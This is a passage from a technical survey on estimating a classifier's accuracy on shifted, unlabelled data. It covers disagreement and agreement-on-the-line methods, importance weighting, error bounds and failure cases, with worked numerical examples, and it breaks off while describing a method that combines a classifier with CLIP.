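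*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same result by splitting squared error into squared bias and variance. The disagreement rate equals the variance between runs, and the error rate is half of the total squared error. Calibration makes the squared bias equal to the variance, so half the total equals the variance, and the error rate equals the disagreement rate. In the example, the squared bias and the variance are each 0.32.

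If the votes aren't calibrated, agreement can differ greatly from accuracy. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give an example in which a model puts a probability of 0.8 on a class that is correct only 30% of the time. Expected agreement is 0.68, but expected accuracy is $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7=0.38$. More generally, if a share $q$ of the runs vote for one of two classes and a share $r$ of the inputs belong to that class, agreement exceeds accuracy by $(2q-1)(q-r)$. For the class with the most votes, this difference is positive whenever the vote is overconfident, so agreement then overestimates accuracy, as average confidence does.

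Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the argument is circular. The votes have to be calibrated on the target data, but checking this requires target labels, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. Calibration on the source data does not guarantee calibration on the target data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on other CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

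In the same experiment, test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two levelled off even though calibration kept getting worse. So disagreement tracks error better than the calibration argument can explain. The bound that Jiang and colleagues prove is also loose. In the CIFAR-10 example, it allows a gap of 9.8 points between error and disagreement, but the actual gap was 3.0. Their theorem concerns averages over many runs, while in practice a single pair of networks is usually enough. They measured how little the results vary between pairs but could not fully explain it.

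In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) offer an explanation that doesn't assume calibration. They compared what 20 networks had learnt from CIFAR-10 and found that a few features occur in many images, while most are rare. Images with few features were classified correctly more often. They then analysed an idealised case in which every image has either a few common features or many rare ones, and networks tend to learn the common ones. In this case, the equality between disagreement and test error follows from how the features are distributed. The analysis also shows how to construct realistic data for which the equality fails, for example by merging classes. If this is right, the equality depends on the data as well as on the training method, and a shift in the data could break it.

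The results under distribution shift are mixed. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on the four styles in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). For networks first trained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately for nine of the twelve combinations of training style and test style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later tested agreement as a direct estimate of accuracy and found an MAE of 6.7 points on ImageNetV2, the re-collected ImageNet test set, and 9.0 points on satellite images from new times and regions.

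### Training models to disagree

Estimating accuracy from disagreement works poorly when models share mistakes, because their agreement on those mistakes counts as evidence of accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried to solve this with self-training ensembles, which they train to disagree with the classifier where it is wrong.

1. Train several "check" models on the source data.
2. Run them on the target data. Wherever their majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction, mark the input as a probable mistake and give it the majority's label.
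3. Train the check models again on the source data and the marked inputs, with a small weight on the latter. This encourages them to keep disagreeing with the classifier there and can help them find more mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times. The estimated accuracy is the share of target inputs left unmarked.

For example, if the check models disagree with the classifier on 120 of 1,000 images in the first round and on 180 in the last, the estimated accuracy falls from 88% to 82%.

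Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate under three conditions. The check models must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right. They must keep disagreeing with the classifier on the inputs already marked. On the classifier's remaining mistakes, they must either be right or disagree among themselves. The third condition is the hardest to meet, and nobody can verify it without labels, because that requires knowing which predictions are mistakes.

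One version of the method starts the check models from different random weights. Another also trains them to represent source and target inputs in similar ways. Over 12 pairs of digit collections, the version with matched representations had a mean absolute error of 2.3 points, compared with 16.4 for the version with only random starts and 40.4 for average confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the errors were 2.2, 14.9 and 35.3 points. The low errors on these tasks therefore depended on adapting the check models to the target data as well as varying their random starts. Adaptation can make the estimate worse when the mix of classes changes, because it may align one class in the source data with a different class in the target data. On camera-trap photographs with a changed mix, the version with only random starts did better. Choosing the right version therefore requires some idea of how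 the data have shifted.

The comparison didn't include DoC or ATC. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every new batch of target data requires training a new ensemble. Chen and colleagues used five check models and five rounds for most tasks.

### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues use agreement between models without assuming that it equals accuracy. Their method builds on a 2021 finding by Miller and colleagues. If you plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many models, the points often lie close to a straight line. You could use this line to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels.

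Baek and colleagues instead plotted pairs of models, with each pair's agreement on source data on one axis and its agreement on target data on the other. For neural networks, whenever the models' source and target accuracies lay on a line, these points did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement can be measured without labels, so the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line.

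The lines are straight only after a transformation. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has this share of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be a pair's agreement on source and target data. One fits the slope $\alpha$ and the intercept $\beta$ in

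$$\Phi^{-1}(g_T)\approx\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(g_S)+\beta$$

by ordinary linear regression over all pairs, and then estimates the target accuracy of a model with source accuracy $a_S$ as

$$\hat a_T=\Phi\bigl(\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S)+\beta\bigr).$$

Suppose three networks A, B and C agree as often as this table shows.

| Pair | Source agreement | Probit | Target agreement | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
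| A and B | 93.3% | 1.50 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| A and C | 90.3% | 1.30 | 79.4% | 0.82 |
| B and C | 86.4% | 1.10 | 73.9% | 0.64 |

When the source probit falls by 0.20, the target probit falls by 0.18, so the slope is 0.9. The intercept is $1.00-0.9\times1.50=-0.35$. If A has a source accuracy of 92%, its source probit is 1.405. Its estimated target probit is then $0.9\times1.405-0.35=0.915$, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 82%.

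Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. It uses A's own behaviour on the target data only indirectly, through the fitted line. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For each pair it requires

$$\tfrac12\,(z_T+z'_T)=\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(z_S+z'_S)+\beta+r,$$

where $z_S$ and $z'_S$ are the probits of the two models' source accuracies, $z_T$ and $z'_T$ are the unknown probits of their target accuracies, and $r$ is the pair's height above the line. If two models agree on the target data more than the line predicts, this equation raises their average estimate. Three models give three equations for three unknowns, so three is the minimum. With more models, the equations usually conflict, and a regression finds the best compromise.

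The two lines differ slightly. On ImageNetV2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with a source accuracy of 80%, the accuracy line gives a target accuracy of 68.7% and the agreement line gives 70.7%.

The match seems to be specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues also tested older classifiers, including logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, on foggy CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies of these classifiers fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreements followed different lines. The method is therefore unsuitable for a lender who uses a random forest, for example. The networks can have different architectures, and even pairs of inaccurate networks followed the line.

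### How accurate the estimates were

The table gives the MAE in percentage points from Baek and colleagues' experiments, which used networks from 2022 or earlier. DoC is the direct estimate.

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Agreement itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
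| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| Satellite images, new times and regions | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |

ALine-D was much more accurate than agreement alone, so most of the benefit came from fitting the line. Its advantage over ATC was small on most datasets, and ATC was better on ImageNetV2. ATC needs only the classifier itself, which makes it the more practical choice when the errors are this similar. But ATC did worse for networks with low target accuracy, while ALine-D worked about equally well for good and bad networks. (DoC's figure for ImageNetV2 needs some caution. The same row of the original table gives average confidence an error of 66.2 points, which is almost certainly a misprint.)

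These results are for estimating accuracy as a number. The method is less useful for ranking models. If the slope is positive, ALine-S always ranks models by their source accuracy, whatever the target data. ALine-D can change that order only through the distances from the line. *ODP-Bench* includes this method in its comparison of rankings and concludes that current methods do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

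### The built-in check and its cost

Unlike AC, DoC and ATC, the agreement method includes a check on whether its estimate can be trusted, because unlabelled data are enough to show whether the agreement points lie on a line. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, the agreement points lay close to a line when the accuracy points did, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 for both. For tumour slides from new hospitals and photographs from new camera traps, neither set of points was close to a line, so the check would have correctly warned against trusting ALine-D, whose error rose to about 5 percentage points.

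The method requires a collection of models. Three are enough to compute an estimate, but they give only three points, too few to tell whether the relationship is linear. The models also have to differ in quality, since points bunched together don't determine a slope. Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of their other main datasets. Public collections of ImageNet models already exist, so one only has to run the networks, but for a hospital's own X-ray task, somebody would have to train them.

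Saving copies of a single network during training takes less compute than training several networks separately. When Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to such copies, its MAE was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for separately trained networks. The estimates from saved copies are still useful, but this approach isn't available to someone who has only the final version of a model.

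### Why a straight line is not proof

Agreement doesn't depend on the true labels, so the check can't detect a change in which label a given input should have. When scammers copy the wording of genuine texts about missed parcels, accuracy falls, but every pair of models agrees as often as before and the agreement line stays the same.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, found this problem in experiments as well as in theory. They studied a simplified two-layer neural network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second is trained. They measured disagreement as the squared difference between two networks' numerical outputs. On corrupted images and on tumour slides from another hospital, disagreement followed a clear line, but the prediction error did not. They attribute this to a change in how the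 labels relate to the inputs. For the tumour slides, Baek and colleagues found instead that the agreement between full neural networks was not linear either. So the check may work better for the networks people use than for simplified ones, but its success depends on the kind of model.

Lee and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified setting, disagreement on the target data is an exact linear function of disagreement on the source data if the network has more random features than training examples and is trained without a penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the relation is only approximate. There is no linear relation if the network has fewer features than examples, or if the two networks share the same random first layer and differ only in their training data.

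They also find a more worrying problem for the estimate: in this setting, the error line and the disagreement line have the same slope but can have different intercepts. Disagreement can then pass the check perfectly and still give a wrong estimate. In the example with networks A, B and C, suppose the true accuracy line has an intercept of −0.50 instead of −0.35. A's target accuracy is then about 78%, not 82%, and we could not detect the difference from the agreements.

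The accuracy line can even slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the type of object. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate on the source data were also more accurate on the target data. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised all of them, the networks with the highest source accuracy tended to have the lowest target accuracy. Experiments on coloured digits showed the same reversal when label noise was high but not when it was low.

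This happens because a network can't memorise a wrong label using the features that determine the right one. A picture of a 7 labelled as a small number still has the shape of a 7, so the network has to use something incidental, such as its colour. This does little harm on source data but causes errors on target data, where the incidental features change. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. Stopping training before the satellite networks had memorised every label restored a positive relation, though a weaker one than with clean labels.

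Sanyal and colleagues studied accuracy, not agreement, and Baek and colleagues left negative relations for future work, so it is unclear how the agreement method would behave here. If the agreement line also sloped downward, the estimates could still be right, but if it sloped upward, the check would pass and ALine-S would give its highest estimates to the networks that do worst on the target data.

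## What must be assumed for an estimate to be correct?

Unlabelled data can't show how likely each label is for a given input, so every estimator fills this gap with an assumption, stated or not. Garg and colleagues proved how strong that assumption must be.

Suppose that, with unlimited data, we know the source distribution exactly, including labels, and the distribution of inputs in the target data. Suppose we also accept some assumption about the shift. By the theorem, we can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our knowledge and the assumption together leave only one possible $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input in the target data.

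In the first half of the proof, $p_t(y\mid x)$ is known, so the accuracy can be calculated as the probability that the classifier is right on each input, averaged over the target inputs. For the second half, suppose that there are two classes and that the available data are consistent with two versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$, P and Q. Consider a classifier that, wherever P and Q differ, predicts the label that is less likely under P than under Q. This classifier is less accurate if P is true than if Q is true, but the available data are the same in both cases, so any method must give the wrong accuracy in at least one of them.

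The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, and its proof depends on picking a classifier to suit the two rival possibilities. Less knowledge may be enough for a particular classifier. For example, if a classifier predicts label 1 for every input, its accuracy is the share of label 1 in the target data. An estimator can therefore still work for the classifiers and shifts that people have in practice, even though the theorem rules out a universal estimator.

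### Two accuracies from the same data

Suppose a model diagnoses flu using only whether the patient has a fever. In the source data, half of the patients have no fever (input *a*) and half have one (input *b*). The chance of flu (label 1) is 0.1 on *a* and 0.7 on *b*. The model predicts "no flu" on *a* and "flu" on *b*, so its accuracy is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.7=0.80$. In the target data, 75% of the patients have a fever.

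Under covariate shift, the clinic sees more feverish patients, but a feverish patient is as likely to have flu as before. The accuracy is $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.7=0.75$.

Under label shift, flu has become more common, and its symptoms are the same as before:

1. Of 100 source patients, 40 have flu, and 35 of these have a fever, which is 87.5%. Of the 60 without flu, 15 have a fever, which is 25%. Label shift leaves both percentages unchanged.
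2. If a share $q$ of the target patients have flu, the share with a fever is $0.875q+0.25(1-q)$. This equals 0.75 when $q=0.8$.
3. The model is right about flu patients with a fever and about other patients without one. Its accuracy is $0.8\times0.875+0.2\times0.75=0.85$.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any estimator must produce the same estimate for both. Suppose the model is calibrated on source data, with a confidence of 0.9 on *a* and 0.7 on *b*. Average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, so the direct DoC estimate is 0.75. This is correct under covariate shift but 10 points too low under label shift, because the model has become underconfident by that amount.

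COT, which assumes that the classes are as common as before, gives an even lower estimate of 0.61. If that assumption holds, a low estimate is correct. The model diagnoses flu in 75% of the target patients, so if only 40% have it, at least 35% of all the patients are misdiagnosed.

Covariate shift alone is not enough to make DoC correct. Suppose the feverish patients are half adults, about whom the model is right 80% of the time, and half children, about whom it is right 60% of the time. A confidence of 0.7 is calibrated for the group as a whole. If all the feverish patients in the target data are children, the model's accuracy on them falls to 60% and its confidence stays at 0.7. So DoC also needs the confidence to be right within every group whose share may change. (The problem with cows and camels in which ATC is provably correct is a covariate shift too, since the animal's shape determines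 the label before and after the shift.)

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of patients with a fever must lie between 25% and 87.5%, so if it were 95%, label shift could not be the whole explanation. Covariate shift is compatible with any share, so this test cannot rule it out.

(Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, and state that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier. This is too strong, and it rests on a sign slip in their derivation. If the chance of flu were 0.1 without a fever and 0.9 with one, the model would be right about 90% of the patients with each input and 90% of those with each label. Both assumptions would then give an accuracy of 90%.)

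### Importance weighting

Once someone has chosen an assumption, importance weighting turns it into an estimate. The method counts the model's correct predictions on labelled source data, but gives more weight to examples of a kind that is more common in the target data:

$$\hat a_T=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}w(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y].$$

Under covariate shift, the weight is $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, the input's frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data. Under label shift, it is $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, the same ratio for the label. Of the 100 source patients in the example, the model correctly classifies 45 without a fever and 35 with one. The covariate-shift weights are 0.5 and 1.5, which give $22.5+52.5=75$ correct predictions. The label-shift weights are 1/3 for patients without flu and 2 for those with it, which give $15+70=85$.

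In practice, one has to estimate the weights. For covariate shift, one can train a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs. If the classifier gives a feverish patient a probability of 0.6 of coming from the target data, that patient's weight is $0.6/0.4=1.5$.

The label weights are harder to estimate because the target labels are missing. Step 2 above shows one way to infer the weights from how often the model predicts each class. This works only if the classes look different enough. If two diseases cause exactly the same symptoms, the inputs can be used to estimate their combined share but not the share of each.

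Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) build on an earlier method of theirs that starts from a guess at the label weights. Its estimate approaches the correct value as the data grow, even if the guess is wrong, but a bad guess makes the estimate very imprecise. Their new method replaces the guess with an estimate of the weights and achieves the best possible precision in large samples. Neither method protects against other kinds of shift.

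Both forms of weighting need overlap between the source and target data. Under label shift, every target label must occur in the source data. Under covariate shift, every target input must be possible in the source data. If 20% of the target patients have a rash that no source patient had, no weighting can make up for the missing examples. If the model is right about 75% of the other patients, its overall accuracy could be anything from 60% to 80%.

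A weighted estimate is also unsteady when the source and target data overlap little. If a kind of patient makes up 1% of the source data and 50% of the target data, each such patient gets a weight of 50. With 1,000 labelled source patients, ten of them then determine half of the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

Photographs and sketches hardly overlap as grids of pixels, and a domain classifier can separate them almost perfectly. Garg and colleagues point out that one can instead compute the weights from a summary of the input, if the summary contains everything needed to predict the label. This makes overlap easier to achieve, but the relation between the summary and the label must also stay the same.

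### A churn model under two kinds of change

In October 2026, Leest and colleagues measured how much error the wrong assumption can cause. They took the music service's model of which subscribers will leave and estimated its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of leavers that the model finds) under the two changes that can lower recorded listening. They simulated a change in behaviour by increasing the share of less active users, and a failed data join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows while keeping the same users.

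They compared importance weighting by inputs with a form of optimal transport. Unlike COT, this form of transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one at the lowest total transport cost and copies the old label. It assumes that the recorded features have shifted while the outcomes have stayed the same. The table gives the average error in the F1 score over 30 random draws.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
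|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true and did worse than using no method when the assumption was false. After the failed join, many active users had a recorded activity of zero. Importance weighting gave more weight to old users with zero activity, who really were inactive and more likely to leave. Optimal transport made the opposite mistake when behaviour changed, because it kept the old outcomes even though the new users were more likely to leave.

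When both changes happened together, an estimate that assumed no change was better than either method's. The error of that estimate was also smaller than under either change alone, which suggests that the two effects partly cancelled.

The data pipeline can often show which change occurred. If it logs failed joins, one can reproduce the same failure rate in old labelled data and then weight that data by features the fault did not affect. Leest and colleagues tested this combination on faults that made data go missing while the population also changed. For the churn model, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across 12 public datasets, the corresponding errors were 1.7, 2.6, 5.8 and 3.4 points.

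These conditions favoured the method, because Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and gave it full information about them. In a simulated 12-week deployment, the combined estimate missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the added faults, and it came as the share of users who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish its cause.

### Bounds instead of estimates

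Someone who can't justify an assumption strong enough for a single number may still be able to justify a limit, such as "accuracy is at least 70%". Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compute such a limit from unlabelled target data:

1. Train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic is a linear classifier that uses the model's last-layer features or its raw scores.
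2. On held-out data, subtract the rate of disagreement on source inputs from the rate on target inputs. The result is the disagreement discrepancy.
3. Add the discrepancy and a margin for sampling error to the model's source error. The sum is the upper bound on its target error.

The reasoning starts from an identity. If the critic gave the true label for every input, disagreeing with it would be the same as being wrong, and the discrepancy would equal the accuracy gap exactly. Nobody has that critic for the target data, so Rosenfeld and Garg use one that makes the gap look as large as possible. Write $\varepsilon_S$ for the model's measured source error, $\hat\Delta$ for the measured discrepancy, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ for the numbers of source and target examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the target error satisfies

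$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_S+\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

provided that the true labels don't have a larger discrepancy with the model than the critic does.

Suppose the source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source inputs and 21% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the target error is at most 26% before adding the margin. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the margin is 3.4 points, so the target accuracy is at least 70.6%. With 68 target images, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, the margin exceeds 18 points.

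In the flu example, the worst possible critic disagrees with the model about every feverish patient. These are 50% of the source patients and 75% of the target patients, so the discrepancy is 25 points. Without a margin, the error is at most 45% and the accuracy at least 55%. Both candidate accuracies, 75% and 85%, are above 55%, so a user doesn't have to choose between covariate shift and label shift. But if another virus began to cause most of the fevers, the accuracy could fall below 55%. The bound doesn't rule this out, because Rosenfeld and Garg assume that a single rule labels both source and target inputs.

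They justify the remaining assumption by arguing that nobody chose the true labels to make this particular model fail, whereas the critic is trained to choose such labels. This is plausible for naturally occurring shifts. However, they note that the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from the sampling terms. It can therefore help readers judge whether the bound is believable, but it isn't independent evidence that the bound holds.

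Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images. The table covers models whose training did not deliberately make source and target features similar. Coverage is the share of cases in which the estimate did not exceed the true accuracy.

| Method | MAE, points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC, entropy | 6.7 | 30% |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% |
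| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on raw scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| The same without the sampling margin | 8.3 | 76% |

The point estimators exceeded the true accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases. They were not designed to err on the low side, but even an unbiased estimator would exceed it only about half the time. The bound is reliable but loose. With a critic on features, it was on average 28 points below the true accuracy, so a model with 80% accuracy would typically get a guarantee of about 52%. A critic on raw scores is less able to disagree, which brings the bound closer to the true accuracy but adds a small risk of exceeding it.

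The bound is less reliable for models trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic with a large discrepancy could tell them apart, because its agreement with the model suggests source data and its disagreement suggests target data. This training therefore keeps the discrepancy small, even if the model makes many mistakes on the target data. For these models, coverage fell to 75% when the critic used raw scores but stayed at 100% when it used features.

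### Tighter bounds and a flaw in the critic's training

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) try to tighten the bound where source and target inputs overlap. There, the critic is trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on similar target inputs, which can make it disagree more than necessary. They use a domain classifier to reduce the reward for disagreement on target inputs that resemble source inputs. They must also assume that, in the overlap, the model is wrong no more often on target data than on source data.

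With critics on raw scores, Mishra and Liu's change reduced the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. Both methods used $\delta=0.01$, so about 99% of the bounds should have held. They suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

Training the critic requires a smooth loss function in place of the yes-or-no count of disagreements, and the one Rosenfeld and Garg chose for the original method is also flawed. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, this loss can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic of any complexity. A critic that maximises the discrepancy should disagree wherever an input is more common in the target data than in the source data. With ten classes, the loss makes the critic agree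 if the input is at least 56% as common in the source data as in the target data. The measured discrepancy is then too small, and the bound looks tighter than it should.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of models and shifts, using it gave a discrepancy at least as large as using the original loss. But for small values of $\delta$, bounds from both losses failed more often than the chosen rate, which leaves some doubt about the near-perfect coverage in the original experiments.

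A related bound applies to conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of labels meant to contain the right one a chosen share of the time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled target data to bound how far the actual share can differ from the chosen one. This bound can also be loose without prior knowledge of the shift.

### The term that no one can measure

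Disagreement discrepancy is a practical adaptation of older bounds from learning theory. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a form of these bounds in which the target error is at most the sum of the source error, the largest discrepancy that any classifier in a chosen family has with the model, and the joint error. The joint error is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can achieve. It measures how well one classifier can fit both sets of labels, and in general nobody can estimate it without target labels.

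In the flu example under covariate shift, the source error is 20% and the largest discrepancy is 25 points. The best single rule is the model itself, whose source and target errors add up to a joint error of $20+25=45$ points. Adding the source error, the discrepancy and the joint error gives a bound of $20+25+45=90\%$ on the target error, although the true error is 25%. Rosenfeld and Garg get a much tighter bound by leaving out the joint error, which is zero only if one rule in the family labels all source and target inputs correctly.

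Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective removes the source error from the sum. The joint error remains, and in the worst case no method can avoid it.

### Learning algorithms that may refuse

An algorithm can also respond to an unknown shift by refusing to make predictions. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then accept or reject the target data as a whole. If the algorithm accepts, it must supply a classifier whose target error is below a chosen limit. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must accept, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

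One of their algorithms compares the moments of the source and target data, which are averages of single features and of products of several features. If the moments differ too much, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled source data and predicts the class from the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match, two polynomials that are close on source data are also close on target data.

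The guarantee assumes that the source inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, but assumes nothing about the target inputs. It covers simple kinds of classifier, such as linear rules and decision trees. It also assumes that one rule labels both datasets. If no rule fits both, the error limit grows with the joint error, which is the lowest total error that any one rule can reach on the two datasets. Klivans and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable.

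The basic definition also lets the algorithm reject when the inputs differ only slightly, as real datasets nearly always do. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) develops versions that must accept moderate differences. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. In all of this work the algorithm trains its own model, so the results don't certify a network that is already deployed.

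Other algorithms reject individual inputs and classify the rest. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting individual inputs is computationally no harder than rejecting whole datasets when nothing is assumed about the source inputs. An efficient algorithm of either kind for linear rules would therefore solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. This obstacle does not arise if the algorithm can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the target data.

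Labels from the target data help more directly. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that a label-free method for prediction sets may be justified if someone has verified the type of shift, and that an unrestricted shift calls for a labelled target sample. A small sample can be enough to choose between two specific assumptions. In the flu example, a clinic could test 40 target patients who have no fever. About 4 of them would have flu under covariate shift, and about 16 under label shift.

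## Which changes in the data or the model make the estimates fail?

No estimator can be right under every shift, but the shifts that make it fail need not be realistic. Experiments show that the estimators also fail on realistic data, and that changing the model can make them fail too. Estimates can be wrong by more than 90 percentage points, and only some of the failures are detectable from the unlabelled data.

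### Inputs chosen because models misread them

The largest errors in Guillory and colleagues' ImageNet experiment came from ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, selected using one such classifier's predictions. The accuracy of the 12 networks fell by 87 points on average. Estimates of this drop were off by 47.6 points for AC, 47.4 for direct DoC and 38.9 for DoC fitted on corruptions.

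Confidence no longer predicts accuracy when inputs are chosen because the model misclassifies them. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 photographs with a confidence of 0.7 each and gets 700 right. If we keep only the 300 mistakes, the average confidence is still 0.7 but the accuracy is zero. A spammer who tries many wordings and sends only those that get past a filter selects messages in the same way. Mistakes also carried over from one network to another on ImageNet-A, where accuracy fell by at least 74 points for all 12 networks.

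On ImageNet-A, accuracy fell about 2.2 times as much as confidence. The average gap was 87 points and the direct estimate had an error of 47, which implies that DoC was about 39 points. The lines fitted on corruptions predicted a gap of about 48 points, only 1.2 times DoC. Fitting them on the natural datasets raised the prediction to about 57 points and cut the error to 29.3, the lowest of any method in the experiment but still far too large for the estimate to be acted on. The worst method, a domain-classifier score fitted on corruptions, had an average error of 111 points, so it sometimes predicted accuracies outside the range from 0 to 100%. A user would at least have noticed that confidence fell by almost 40 points, but could not have known that accuracy fell more than twice as much.

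### Subgroups missing from the training data

For their tests on new subgroups, Garg and colleagues used BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks that group ImageNet's classes into broader ones. For example, a network might learn "bear" from brown and black bears and then have to classify polar bears, choosing from the same list of possible answers.

The table gives the MAE, in percentage points, that Garg and colleagues measured after temperature scaling. ATC uses entropy as its score. Both the familiar and the new subgroups include corrupted and re-collected images.

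| Benchmark | DoC, familiar | DoC, new | ATC, familiar | ATC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Entity-13 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 15.6 | 29.3 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

New subgroups probably harm the estimates more than corruptions do, because they can make the network wrong without making it much less confident. Blur weakens the evidence for every class, so the raw scores move closer together and confidence falls. A sharp photograph of a polar bear still contains plenty of evidence, but some of it, such as white fur, may point to the wrong class.

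Comparing DoC with other simple estimators would probably not have exposed the problem, because their errors were about as large as DoC's on the new subgroups of Living-17. AC was off by 26.1 points, and the agreement between two networks was off by 23.5.

This also explains why a line fitted on one kind of shift gives wrong estimates on another. Suppose accuracy falls by 1.5 points for each point that confidence falls on familiar subgroups, but by 3 points on new ones. If confidence falls by 12 points on a new subgroup, the fitted line predicts that accuracy will drop by 18 points, but it actually drops by 36. The direct estimate, a drop of 12 points, would be off by 24, so the line helps but still misses half of the drop. Garg and colleagues found this pattern on Living-17, where familiar and new subgroups followed visibly different lines. In their refitting test, ATC without any fitting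 had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 13.3 for the fitted DoC.

An outside model can help here because it may have seen polar bears. Li, Zhao and colleagues combine the classifier with CLIP in a method they call FRAP:

1. Choose a temperature for CLIP's scores that makes its probabilities on the target data as similar as possible to the classifier's.
2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
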